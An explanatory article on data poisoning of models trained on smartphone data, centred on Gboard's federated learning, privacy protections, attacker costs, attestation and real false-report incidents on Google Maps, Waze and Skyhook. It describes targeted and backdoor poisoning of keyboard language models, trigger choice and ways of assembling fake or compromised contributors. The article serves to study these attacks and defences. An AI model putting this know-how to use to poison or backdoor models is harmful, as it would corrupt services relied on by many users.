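# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning models trained on user data from smartphones

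## How does data from a phone end up in a model?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker mixes false examples into the genuine data that a machine learning model learns from, which changes the model's behaviour for everyone who uses it. Models that companies train on smartphone data are particularly exposed because the data comes from millions of phones that the companies neither own nor supervise. Whoever controls some of those phones, or some of the accounts on them, decides what they send. Keyboards, speech recognisers, spam filters, traffic maps and AI assistants can all learn partly from this data.

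Much of what outsiders know about this kind of training concerns Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android. Since 2018, Google's researchers have published accounts of how they train its models, so a word typed into Gboard is a convenient example to follow.

### From a typed word to a model

When someone types "running late, see you at the station", Gboard shows a few suggestions above the keys just before the last word. They come from a language model, which uses the words so far to calculate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that the model has 2.4 million parameters with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 6.4 million with one of 30,000, which is small enough for the whole model to run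 on the phone. One model suggests the next word and supplies longer completions. Another re-ranks the candidate words while the user is still typing.

Training sets the model's parameters. The training program gives the model the words "running late, see you at the" and computes the probability that the model assigns to "station" as the next word. For each parameter, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that probability, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that raises it. In symbols, the step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\ell$ measures how badly the model predicted the word, $\nabla \ell$ is the list of slopes of $\ell$, one for each parameter, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many millions of these steps, the model has learned which words people tend to type next.

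The program treats whatever the user typed as correct, even if it is false. A keyboard's developer can therefore train it on text from millions of people without hiring anyone to label examples.

When a phone runs these steps on its own stored sentences, its copy of the parameters changes slightly. That change, one number per parameter, is the phone's update.

### Four routes off the phone

In the simplest arrangement, the phone sends the data itself to the company. A map app reports the phone's position and speed, or a user marks a message as spam or gives a restaurant two stars, and the company stores the record and trains on it. The company can read each record and usually knows which account sent it, so it can look for suspicious ones. Gmail's spam filter learned continuously from newly received mail, and attackers tried to exploit this with millions of emails.

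Some questions can be answered with only a count, such as which new words people have started to type. In these cases, a phone can randomly alter its answer before sending it. Each report then reveals little, but the random changes largely cancel out across many phones. Google used this kind of method to find words missing from Gboard's dictionaries. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* that the method took weeks to run and often found no new words in languages with few users.

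Federated learning leaves the raw data on the phone and sends only the model update. Google introduced it around 2016, and it became the default way to train Gboard's models on what users type.

The developer of an AI assistant first trains a large model on text from the web, then trains it further on instructions paired with good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better. Users' chats and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies can be used for both. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) call user instructions crucial for this further training and warn that they may contain private information that the model then memorises. These models are far too large to train on a phone, so the conversation itself has to leave the device.

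A conversation that leaves the phone does not always become training data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies transcripts from the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. If users have switched on "Improve for everyone", some of their transcripts are encrypted and sent to isolated hardware, where a language model sorts them into topics. The developers receive only approximate totals. False transcripts could still mislead the developers, even if no model were trained on them.

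### One round of federated learning

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner et al., 2019) describes the federated learning procedure in detail. Training proceeds in rounds, and later descriptions of federated training for Gboard follow the same outline.

At the start of each training round, Google's server selects the phones that will take part. Each phone keeps a limited store of recent examples. When it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as WiFi, it reports to the server that it is available and presents an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that it is a genuine device running the genuine app. The server chooses at random among the phones that have checked in and tells the others when to try again. A typical round had a few hundred phones in 2019, and by 2023 rounds for Gboard's language models had 6,500.

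Each chosen phone then downloads the current global model, which all the phones are jointly improving, and a plan that specifies the computation. The phone trains the model on its own stored sentences, subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference. Some phones don't finish because the owner picks them up or the connection fails. Bonawitz and colleagues observed that between 6% and 10% dropped out, so the server typically selected 130% of the number it needed. If too few phones send results in time, the server abandons the round.

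The server now combines the updates. In its plainest form the rule for doing so, the aggregation, is an average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_s \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $\Delta_i$ is the update from phone $i$, $m$ is the number of phones and $\eta_s$ sets how far the server moves the model. With 6,500 phones, each update has a weight of about 0.015% in that round's average. The server sends the new global model to the next batch of phones and the cycle repeats.

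An early next-word model for Gboard needed 3,000 training rounds of two to three minutes each. Over five days, it processed 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its first suggestion matched the word the user typed 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for a simpler model.

Nobody sees the model's suggestions during training. Engineers first test the finished model on a portion of users and compare it with the existing one. If it does well, Google sends it to phones for everyday use, including those of people who contributed nothing to it. A Gboard model usually serves everyone who types a given language in a given country or region.

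### Keeping single contributions out of sight

An update is only a list of numbers, but it can reveal the text it was computed from. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the next-word model used in Gboard and recovered the words a user had typed with high accuracy. They could also reconstruct the word order, and so the sentences. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent the attack. A company that promises to leave typed text on the phone therefore has a reason to avoid seeing individual updates too.

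Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing about any one of them. The idea works with three phones and one number each. Say the numbers are 3, 5 and 4. Each pair of phones secretly agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

- The first and second phones agree on 10, the first and third on 7, the second and third on 2.
- The first phone sends 3 + 10 + 7 = 20.
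- The second sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3.
- The third sends 4 − 7 − 2 = −5.

The server adds 20, −3 and −5 and gets 12, the correct total, because the masks cancel. In a real system, the phones mask every parameter in the update, using masks from a range so large that a masked number carries no usable information. The system also has to handle phones that drop out partway through, because their masks would make the total wrong. In the version Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the phones and the server exchange messages four times. In the last exchange, the remaining phones reveal just enough of their secrets for the server to unmask the total. The server's work grew with the square of the number of phones, which limited each group to a few hundred, but later versions handle thousands.

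Google has used secure aggregation for Gboard less widely than its prominence in the literature might suggest. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists more than thirty models in use and names two trained with secure aggregation, the Spanish model for Spain and the English model for the United States. For the rest, Google relied on organisational protections. According to the white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a separate team runs the aggregation service, which combines updates immediately, keeps no log of individual updates and gives nobody access to them.

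Hiding the updates does not protect the finished model, which might still have memorised somebody's unusual sentence. Differential privacy deals with that. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, and for Gboard the published result is the model. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in that one of them includes everything a particular user contributed. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes $S$,

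$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words, a person's presence can make no outcome more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7. With $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000.

Gboard's training meets such a limit by scaling down any update above a fixed size, adding random noise to the combined result and restricting how often one phone may take part. Xu and Zhang list guarantees from $\varepsilon = 0.994$ to $\varepsilon = 13.69$, with $\delta$ at one in ten billion. They regard an $\varepsilon$ of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable. The upper end of that range permits a factor of nearly 900,000, but this is a worst-case bound, and tests that try to extract data from trained models suggest that the real leakage is smaller.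 Training the model with the strongest guarantee, for Portuguese in Brazil, required more than 12,000 phones in every round, and each phone could take part in at most two of the 2,000 rounds.

So the server need not see any individual phone's update, and the engineers who receive the model cannot reconstruct one from it. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that when a model starts to behave oddly, nobody at the company can inspect the updates one by one to find which phone was responsible.

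### How Google trains Gboard now

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every production Gboard language model that learned from user data did so through federated learning with a formal differential privacy guarantee. Google has since been changing where the computation happens.

The change started with the search for new words. In March 2025 Google announced that phones would stop randomising those reports themselves. Phones now encrypt the words and upload them to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server's processor that can prove which program it runs. That program counts the words, adds noise and releases only the common ones. The old method gave a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$ per phone per day against a server that looked at individual reports. The new method gives $\varepsilon = \ln 3$ (a factor of three) per phone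 per week. Van Overveldt and Ramage credit the new method with finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

Model training has followed. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones no longer calculate updates. Each phone checks a public log of the exact programs allowed to decrypt its data, then encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. A key service, also running in trusted hardware, releases the keys only to those programs, and the keys expire after a set time. The whole training loop runs inside the isolated hardware on Google's servers. Google's staff can see which uploads a round uses but not what they contain. This privacy depends on the hardware's isolation, which researchers have found ways to weaken.

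Google also calls this federated learning. Under the older definition, raw data never left the phone. The definition Google's researchers proposed in 2024 instead requires that users keep control over which computations can be run on their data.

The new system greatly increases coverage. When Google trained a Japanese model with the old method, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task from the server. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The old method also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, which would have helped an attacker who kept many phones constantly charging. The new system can use every upload an equal number of times. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum number of rounds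 in which any one phone could take part fell from eight to three.

Google also compared an English model trained this way with the existing one, testing each version on 3.5 million phones. Users typed at about the same speed and changed the model's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy loss, measured on a related scale, was a third of what it had been. The models so far have had at most 10 million parameters. Google has used the system for several of Gboard's languages, though possibly not for all of them.

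Features such as proofreading need a much larger model, which Google trains with synthetic data. It prompts large language models trained only on public text to produce imitation phone conversations, for instance by turning a web article into a chat. Small models also start their training on this synthetic data. Before any training on user data, it improved the accuracy of their next-word prediction by 22.8% compared with ordinary web text. Xu and Zhang nevertheless call the later training on user data critical.

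Users' typing affects the proofreading model indirectly. Small models trained on phones with federated learning help to score the synthetic sentences, and those that look more like real typing get more weight in the large model's training. False typing on enough phones could in principle shift those weights, but an attacker would find the effect hard to control.

Another design, which Google announced in May 2026, combines cryptography with trusted hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which a phone sends one encrypted message and doesn't have to stay online. Small committees of other phones hold what the server needs to decrypt the noisy total, so individual reports stay encrypted even inside the isolated hardware. Google built it for statistics, initially on how well Android's on-device safety features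 work, and has not announced it for Gboard's models.

Apple and Meta have built comparable systems. Apple's has contributed to speech recognition in Siri and to the QuickType keyboard. Meta's, called Papaya, doesn't use synchronised rounds. Phones calculate updates at their own pace, and trusted hardware on the server combines them as they arrive.

### Kinds of poisoning

The usual terms for attacks on this process come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), separates attacks by what the attacker controls.

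In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples. On a keyboard, the attacker could type or script thousands of false sentences into an unmodified copy of Gboard, which then correctly computes an update from them. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly. An attacker who controls a phone in federated learning can do this by ignoring the phone's stored text and sending a forged update with any values they choose. Data poisoning is possible wherever a model learns from users. Model poisoning from a phone requires a server that accepts updates from phones. Google's encrypted-upload system no longer accepts them because the program in the trusted hardware computes the updates itself, so an attacker can only supply false examples.

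Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse in general. For example, compromised phones might send in random strings of words until everyone's suggestions become nonsense. These attacks are usually detectable because they lower the accuracy measures that engineers already watch.

A targeted attack changes a model's output only on inputs the attacker has picked. For example, a keyboard might suggest "fraud" after a certain politician's surname, while every other suggestion is as good as before. The NIST taxonomy describes these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

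A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. For example, a keyboard might work normally until a message mentions a particular film anywhere, then lean towards suggesting "boring" and "refund" whatever the sentence is about. In a next-word model, a backdoor differs little from a targeted attack, since every suggestion depends on the words before it. The difference is that a backdoor's trigger switches the behaviour on across many different sentences.

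Backdoors normally also require the attacker to control some of the input when the model is used, so that they can insert the trigger. On a keyboard, the attacker can avoid this by choosing as the trigger a phrase that people will type anyway. Engineers checking the model on ordinary text will see nothing wrong unless their test sentences happen to contain that phrase.

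## Who could control enough phones, and what would it cost?

One person's typing barely changes an average taken over 6,500 phones. An attacker who relies on false sentences therefore needs many phones, or many accounts if the company treats each account as a separate user. Researchers call the percentage of contributing phones or accounts that the attacker controls the compromised share. An account can cost a few cents and a phone about $25, so the share an attacker can afford depends largely on whether the company counts accounts or phones.

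### Ways to gain contributors

The cheapest method is to register accounts that have no real user. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many independent people. Online services try to stop it by texting a code to a phone number at sign-up, but businesses with thousands of SIM cards sell access to those codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of their prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM costs and photo ID rules push the price up.

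Buying a code doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large supplier worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked over 90% of the time. Many platforms now block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk, so the better suppliers use physical SIM cards in large banks of phones.

If the service accepts data only from its app, the attacker can run the app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer. Running many emulators is cheap, but companies have ways to detect them. An attacker can also buy real phones second-hand, mount them in racks and operate them with scripts. These are harder to distinguish from ordinary users' phones.

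Malware lets an attacker control phones without buying them. A network of infected devices under one operator's control is called a botnet. Fortune (2017) reported that one botnet, WireX, had infected 120,000 phones at its peak that August. Google blocked 300 apps that had spread it, many of them disguised as media players, ringtones or storage managers.

An attacker can also reach phones through software development kits (SDKs), ready-made components that developers build into their apps. Whoever controls a popular kit has code on the phones of everyone who uses an app containing it. IPIDEA, a company that rented out other people's internet connections, spread this way. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that over 600 Android apps contained its kits. According to The News International's *9 million Android phones hijacked worldwide in hacker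 network*, IPIDEA offered the kits to developers as a legitimate way to earn money.

Android isolates apps from one another, so a malicious game on a phone normally can't change the sentences that Gboard has stored or the update it computes. To do that, an attacker needs much wider control of the phone, or control of the keyboard app itself.

Real users can also act together, and some will do it for money. Google warns phone owners about apps that pay for "unused bandwidth", which often recruit devices for criminal networks. A singer's fans might agree without payment to type her name after a certain phrase. Their phones and accounts would all be genuine, so the training program could not distinguish their campaign from a change in how people write.

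### Who would want to do it

Fraudsters could use a poisoned model to steer people to harmful pages or apps. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who makes a phishing page appear to be a popular choice of browser homepage, or a malicious app appear widely used. A company might do the same for its own product.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a company could gain from lowering the accuracy of a competitor's model by a few percentage points. The other company might not notice, because it has no independent measure of how accurate the model should have been. Its engineers would see a sudden fall in accuracy, but if attackers had held the model back from the start, its performance could look like the best the data allows.

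States already pay for influence online. The Cambridge researchers examined prices before 61 national elections and found that fake accounts became 12% more expensive on Telegram and 15% more expensive on WhatsApp. They attribute the rise to influence operations, which need local numbers there because other users can see them. On Facebook and Instagram, where operations can use accounts registered in any country, they found no link between prices and elections. The prices don't show who bought the accounts, and the researchers think state agencies often use their own infrastructure.

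Protesters poison data because they object to how a company uses it or to how the company's service affects them. For example, some residents report false traffic jams to keep drivers off their street. Users who resent having their chats used for training could rate good answers as bad. Organising a protest mainly takes the effort of persuading people to join, and the participants may not care whether it makes a profit.

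### The argument from cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wrote their paper because they thought poisoning researchers had assumed impossibly powerful attackers. The leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and some defences were designed for 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

They consider how an attacker could assemble a much smaller number of phones. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, which means removing the restrictions that stop an owner from altering the system software. Or the attacker could pay for access to an existing botnet or build one by compromising a popular app or SDK. The phones would then have to evade both antimalware services and Android's checks against abuse.

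Forging updates also requires paying a skilled engineering team. The app changes with each release, and so do the training tasks, so the engineers would have to keep reverse-engineering both to keep their code working. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same team could use the same phones to steal passwords, click on advertisements, defraud banks or demand ransoms. It could even change the app's suggestions on those phones directly, without poisoning the model. Someone inside the company that makes the app might reach a share above 10%, but anyone with that much access would probably also control the training server.

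From this, Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is higher for data poisoning because the attacker only needs to supply false data, whereas model poisoning requires breaking into each phone to forge its update. Both limits are informed order-of-magnitude estimates based on surveys of the field and discussions with experts in federated learning, not calculated values.

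For one billion installations, the shares work out as follows:

| Compromised share | Phones | Cost of the phones at $25 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |

If the server chooses phones at random, an attacker who controls 0.01% of the phones will have an average of 0.65 in a round of 6,500, and none in just over half the rounds. An attacker who controls 0.1% will have an average of 6.5 per round.

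A state or a large company could easily spend $2.5 million, so the price of the phones alone can't justify the 0.01% limit. The limit depends on the engineering and on how hard it is to stay undetected.

Attackers may also need far fewer phones than the table suggests, because Gboard has separate models for different languages and regions, and only phones that contribute to the targeted model count. If each of the 17.8 million uploads for the Japanese model came from a different phone, 0.01% would be 1,780 phones, costing $44,500, and 0.1% would be 17,800 phones, costing $445,000. In a language with one million contributing phones, 1% would be 10,000 phones, costing $250,000.

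The argument that attackers would choose better-paying crimes applies best to people who want money. Even they don't always have to choose, because a botnet's operator can run advertising fraud and a poisoning program on the same phone. Advertising fraud wouldn't help a state that wants to change which words a keyboard suggests. Changing the app on its own 100,000 phones would affect only those phones, while a poisoned model would reach everyone who uses it.

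### What accounts cost and how large botnets get

For a service that accepts data from any registered account, recent prices undermine the 0.1% limit. A million text-message verifications would cost $260,000 at the average US price and $100,000 at the UK price. Failed codes would raise the cost, and a sudden order of that size probably would too, but the suppliers keep millions of verifications in stock for the two countries. The United Kingdom has passed a law against SIM farms, but its effect on prices is still unclear. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

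Cheap accounts have been available since at least 2019, when Cao and colleagues cited prices of $0.03 to $0.50 for a Google account with a verified phone number. Shejwalkar and colleagues knew that attackers could obtain accounts in bulk, but assumed that a company running federated learning would already have adequate protection against Sybil attacks, so their limits apply only where that protection works. They wrote that if an attacker could operate millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning.

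Botnets are a harder test because they consist of real devices. The largest have far exceeded a million:

- BADBOX 2.0 grew out of an earlier network of 74,000 devices. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Exposes BADBOX 2.0 Scheme* (2025) counted more than a million in March 2025. By July, Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) gave a figure of over 10 million.
- Kimwolf had infected over two million Android devices by January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026).
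- NetNut, which like IPIDEA sold access to home internet connections, had at least two million devices when Google acted against it in July 2026. The estimate comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026).
- XCPE had more than 1.3 million. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) adds that Google's operation against it also cut criminals off from at least 10 million devices infected in other ways.

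Adding these figures together would count some devices twice. Google found NetNut components built for BADBOX 2.0, and XCPE also installed NetNut's software.

The ten million devices in BADBOX 2.0 would equal 1% of Gboard's installations, ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. But they were internet-connected televisions, TV boxes and similar products, on which few people write messages. The devices ran the open-source version of Android without Google's certification, so they couldn't have proved they were certified. They still suited the operators, who needed a screen on which to load advertisements and a home internet connection to rent out, and a TV box supplies both as well as a phone does.

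The phones' location matters too. Most of Kimwolf's devices were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Even if they had all been phones, those in Vietnam would have contributed nothing to a Japanese keyboard model.

There is less evidence from actual phones, but it does not support the limits either. WireX controlled 120,000 phones in 2017, which is 0.012% of a billion and slightly above the limit for model poisoning. Its operators had no need to forge keyboard updates, though, and may not have had enough control to do so. The News International reported that IPIDEA had hijacked over nine million Android phones, a figure that may include other Android devices. Nine million phones would be 0.9% of a billion, but IPIDEA's kits used the phones' internet connections, and nothing suggests that they controlled the keyboards.

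Certification does not rule out this kind of control. Some of the XCPE devices were certified, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Google accuses their manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, of building the backdoor into them and selling access to criminals. According to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026), the devices passed Google's tests because the malicious part loaded only after the first start. It then ran with system-level privileges, and the operators could install apps, capture the screen and simulate button presses. With the same access to a phone, they could type false sentences on an unmodified keyboard. Mediasat also reports that in October 2026 the security company Bitdefender found malware preinstalled on thousands of cheap Android phones.

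Shares of 0.1% and 0.01% are therefore reasonable starting points for a service with a billion users that checks each phone. They are too low for services that check only accounts, and may be too low for languages with few users.

### What attestation proves

Attestation makes a Sybil attack expensive by requiring a genuine phone behind each contributor. Apple's version, App Attest, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The phone signs messages with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Apple describes the phone's part of the procedure, and Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* covers the server's:

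1. The app has the phone create the keys in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of its processor. The private key stays there.
2. The developer's server sends the app a challenge, a value chosen for this one exchange, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The app asks Apple to certify the new key and sends the result, the attestation, to the server.
4. The server verifies the attestation and extracts the public key from it.
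5. When the app later makes an important request, it sends a signed statement called an assertion. The server checks the signature with the stored public key.

If all the checks succeed, the request came from a legitimate copy of the app on a genuine Apple device. Emulators and scripts on rented servers can't pass these checks.

Android developers can use Google's Play Integrity to have their app request a verdict, which their server then examines. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* lists one result for whether the app is the unmodified version that Google Play recognises, and another for whether it is running on a genuine certified Android device.

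The evidence has become harder to fake. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that every verdict on those devices now requires evidence from the phone's hardware. A key that Google placed in protected storage helps prove that the phone started with approved system software. Rooting a phone usually changes that software, so a rooted $25 phone is less useful for forging updates than it was when Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote about SafetyNet, the predecessor of Play Integrity.

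Attestation can't show that the data is true. Someone who types false sentences into an unmodified keyboard on a genuine phone passes every check, and so does a script that taps the screen of a phone in a rack. Attestation also doesn't verify that each phone belongs to a different person, so an attacker with a thousand genuine phones looks like a thousand contributors. Protesters who submit false data from their own phones pass the checks too.

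Attestation mainly prevents forged updates, which require a modified app or a compromised operating system, but it can fail to stop even those. Apple warns that App Attest "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system", and advises developers to treat its result as one part of a wider risk assessment. A flaw in the system software may let an attacker take control after the phone has started normally. A flaw in the hardware that protects the keys could let a modified phone produce valid evidence. The manufacturer may also be the attacker, as XCPE showed.

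Stricter checks would also exclude honest users. Android Enterprise Community's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* states that the strongest verdict on Android 13 and later requires a security update from the past year. Many cheap and older phones no longer receive updates, so a company that required this verdict would lose their owners' data and train its model on the typing of people with newer phones.

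## Has false data from phones already misled live services?

Yes. False reports have made services show traffic jams on empty roads and record the wrong locations for Wi-Fi networks on the maps that phones use to find their position. Most of the clearest cases are demonstrations by researchers or, in one instance, an artist. Spammers have also repeatedly tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, but it is unclear from the public account whether any attempt worked.

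### Live averages and trained models

How long the damage lasts depends on what the service does with the reports. A traffic map only needs to know how fast cars are moving now, so it can average the latest reports and discard the rest. In its simplest form, the estimated speed on a road at time $t$ is

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i \in R_t} v_i$$

where $R_t$ is the set of recent reports, $n_t$ is how many there are and $v_i$ is the speed in report $i$. Once the false reports are too old to belong to $R_t$, they have no effect. The map recovers even if nobody at the company noticed the attack.

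A trained model keeps the effect of old data. Its parameters are the starting values plus every step that training has taken since:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla \ell_t(\theta_t)$$

A false example adds a wrong step to this sum and alters the later steps, because the training program calculates each step from the parameters that the earlier ones produced. Deleting the example from the company's records afterwards does not change the model.

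Further training on genuine data can still weaken the effect of poisoning. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues simulated attackers who mislabelled pictures in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), and found that the model could still become accurate if the poisoning stopped early in training. Attackers did the most harm in the later rounds, when little training on genuine data remained to undo it.

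### False traffic jams

In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video of himself pulling a handcart of 99 second-hand phones through Berlin. Each phone had its own SIM card and Google account and was running navigation in Google Maps. Maps registered the slow-moving phones as heavy traffic and changed the street from green to red, including outside Google's own offices. Weckert claims in his description of the work that this sends drivers down other streets, but he doesn't say how many.

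9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* initially warned that the video of the hack might be fake, but Google responded as if it were genuine. A spokesperson joked that Maps could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but that the company hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports that the jam didn't appear if the cart stood still, and that the street returned to normal when another vehicle using Maps drove past. A plain average of speeds would still have shown a jam, because 99 phones moving at 5 km/h and one car at 50 km/h average only about 5.5 km/h. Google must have given the car's report much more weight, or had some other way to recognise that the road was clear.

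Attestation would not have stopped Weckert, since all his phones were real. A false jam can also happen without an attacker. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that he had the idea after seeing Maps mistake a crowd at a May Day demonstration for traffic.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, had already created false traffic jams using programs that imitated phones running Waze, a navigation app that Google had bought in 2013. One virtual car was enough to make a jam where no real Waze users were driving. To check their first results from Texas, they tried this on 18 roads in five US states and British Columbia, and it worked on all of them.

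On busier roads, an attacker has to outweigh the genuine drivers. To learn how Waze combined conflicting reports, the researchers sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars along the same road and checked the speed Waze displayed. It was closer to the larger group's speed. Three cars at 10 mph and one at 30 mph have an average speed of 15 mph, but the formula the researchers inferred gives about 11 mph. This weighting protects the map from a few odd reports, such as those from a driver who has pulled over, but it also favours an attacker whose virtual cars outnumber the genuine ones.

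In a 50-minute test, three slow virtual cars kept a jam on the map while two others imitated real drivers passing at high speed. The researchers then used a single server to simulate 1,000 cars on a secluded Texas highway. A jam appeared within five minutes and lasted the full hour of the test, even though all 1,000 cars connected from the same internet address.

These jams came from corrupted live averages and disappeared once the false reports stopped. If no other cars came by, a jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes. If passing cars brought the estimated speed back to normal, Waze removed it within two to five minutes. False accident reports also lasted about half an hour. Google Maps displayed them without verification about two minutes after Waze did, whereas the false jams appeared only on Waze.

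The researchers worked on empty roads in the early hours and stopped two tests because real users came near. They also reported their findings to Google. The study had shown that individual Waze users could be followed, and in April 2016 Waze made this harder by reducing how much location data its app sent. That change did not address false reports, though Waze may have changed how it handles them in the decade since the experiments.

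### Checking that phones have met

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence. A program on a server can claim to be anywhere, but it can't pick up a radio signal from a car on the road. They suggested that Waze use this to test whether two phones are really near each other:

1. The server chooses two phones that claim to be close together and sends one of them a random string.
2. That phone broadcasts the string as the name of a temporary Wi-Fi network.
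3. The other phone tells the server which name it received.

A correct answer is good evidence that the phones were close, because a phone's Wi-Fi signal doesn't reach far. On a highway, with cars averaging 65 mph, the test succeeded 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

Over months, the successful tests form a network of phones that have met. An attacker can freely make fake phones "meet" one another by controlling both sides of the exchange. But to connect them to genuine users, the attacker has to take at least one real phone on the road.

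To find the fakes, the server uses an algorithm called SybilRank. It starts from a few trusted points, such as public Wi-Fi networks in known hotels, and calculates the probability of ending at each phone after following links at random for a few steps. A phone's score is that probability divided by how well connected the phone is. Few links lead from genuine phones to fake ones, so the fakes tend to have low scores.

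The researchers simulated 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 fake ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen fake scored lower than a randomly chosen genuine user, where 100% would be perfect and 50% no better than guessing. When the attacker connected all the fakes through one real phone, the figure was above 98%, even after that phone had made 50,000 links with genuine users. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce the figure to 50%.

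At $25 each, 500 phones would cost $12,500, and someone would also have to drive them around. A determined attacker could afford that, but using one real phone for every two fakes costs far more than using accounts at a few cents each.

The researchers had no suitable records of real journeys, so their simulation used a general model of how often people encounter one another. They expected the figures to differ between cities. The defence also does little against an attacker who has real phones in real places. Weckert's 99 phones could have passed the test with the help of passers-by, and a phone infected with malware comes near other phones whenever its owner goes out.

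A company that adopted the defence would also acquire a record of which users had been near each other. That is a serious drawback for a service such as Gboard, which takes great care to avoid seeing what its users type. The defence might also mistake people who rarely leave home for fake users, because they would have few links.

### False entries in Wi-Fi positioning

Phones often work out their position from nearby Wi-Fi access points, the devices that broadcast Wi-Fi networks, especially indoors where GPS is weak. The phone sends the access points' identifiers to a company that keeps a table of their locations. The company updates this table as other phones report their own locations and the access points they detect there.

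The company stores an entry for each access point in this table and replaces it when enough new evidence arrives, so a false entry can remain after the reports that created it have stopped. The table is not a live average or a trained model.

Researchers in Zurich misled Skyhook, whose table of Wi-Fi access point locations the iPhone used at the time. Their study first appeared as *Attacks on public WLAN-based positioning systems* (2009). *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* (Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) describes how they added an access point to the table in the wrong place, then made Skyhook move the entry by about a kilometre. The move took several days. Skyhook checked its data for age and consistency, but the researchers thought it would struggle to detect this kind of attack because ordinary users nearby were unknowingly sending the misleading reports.

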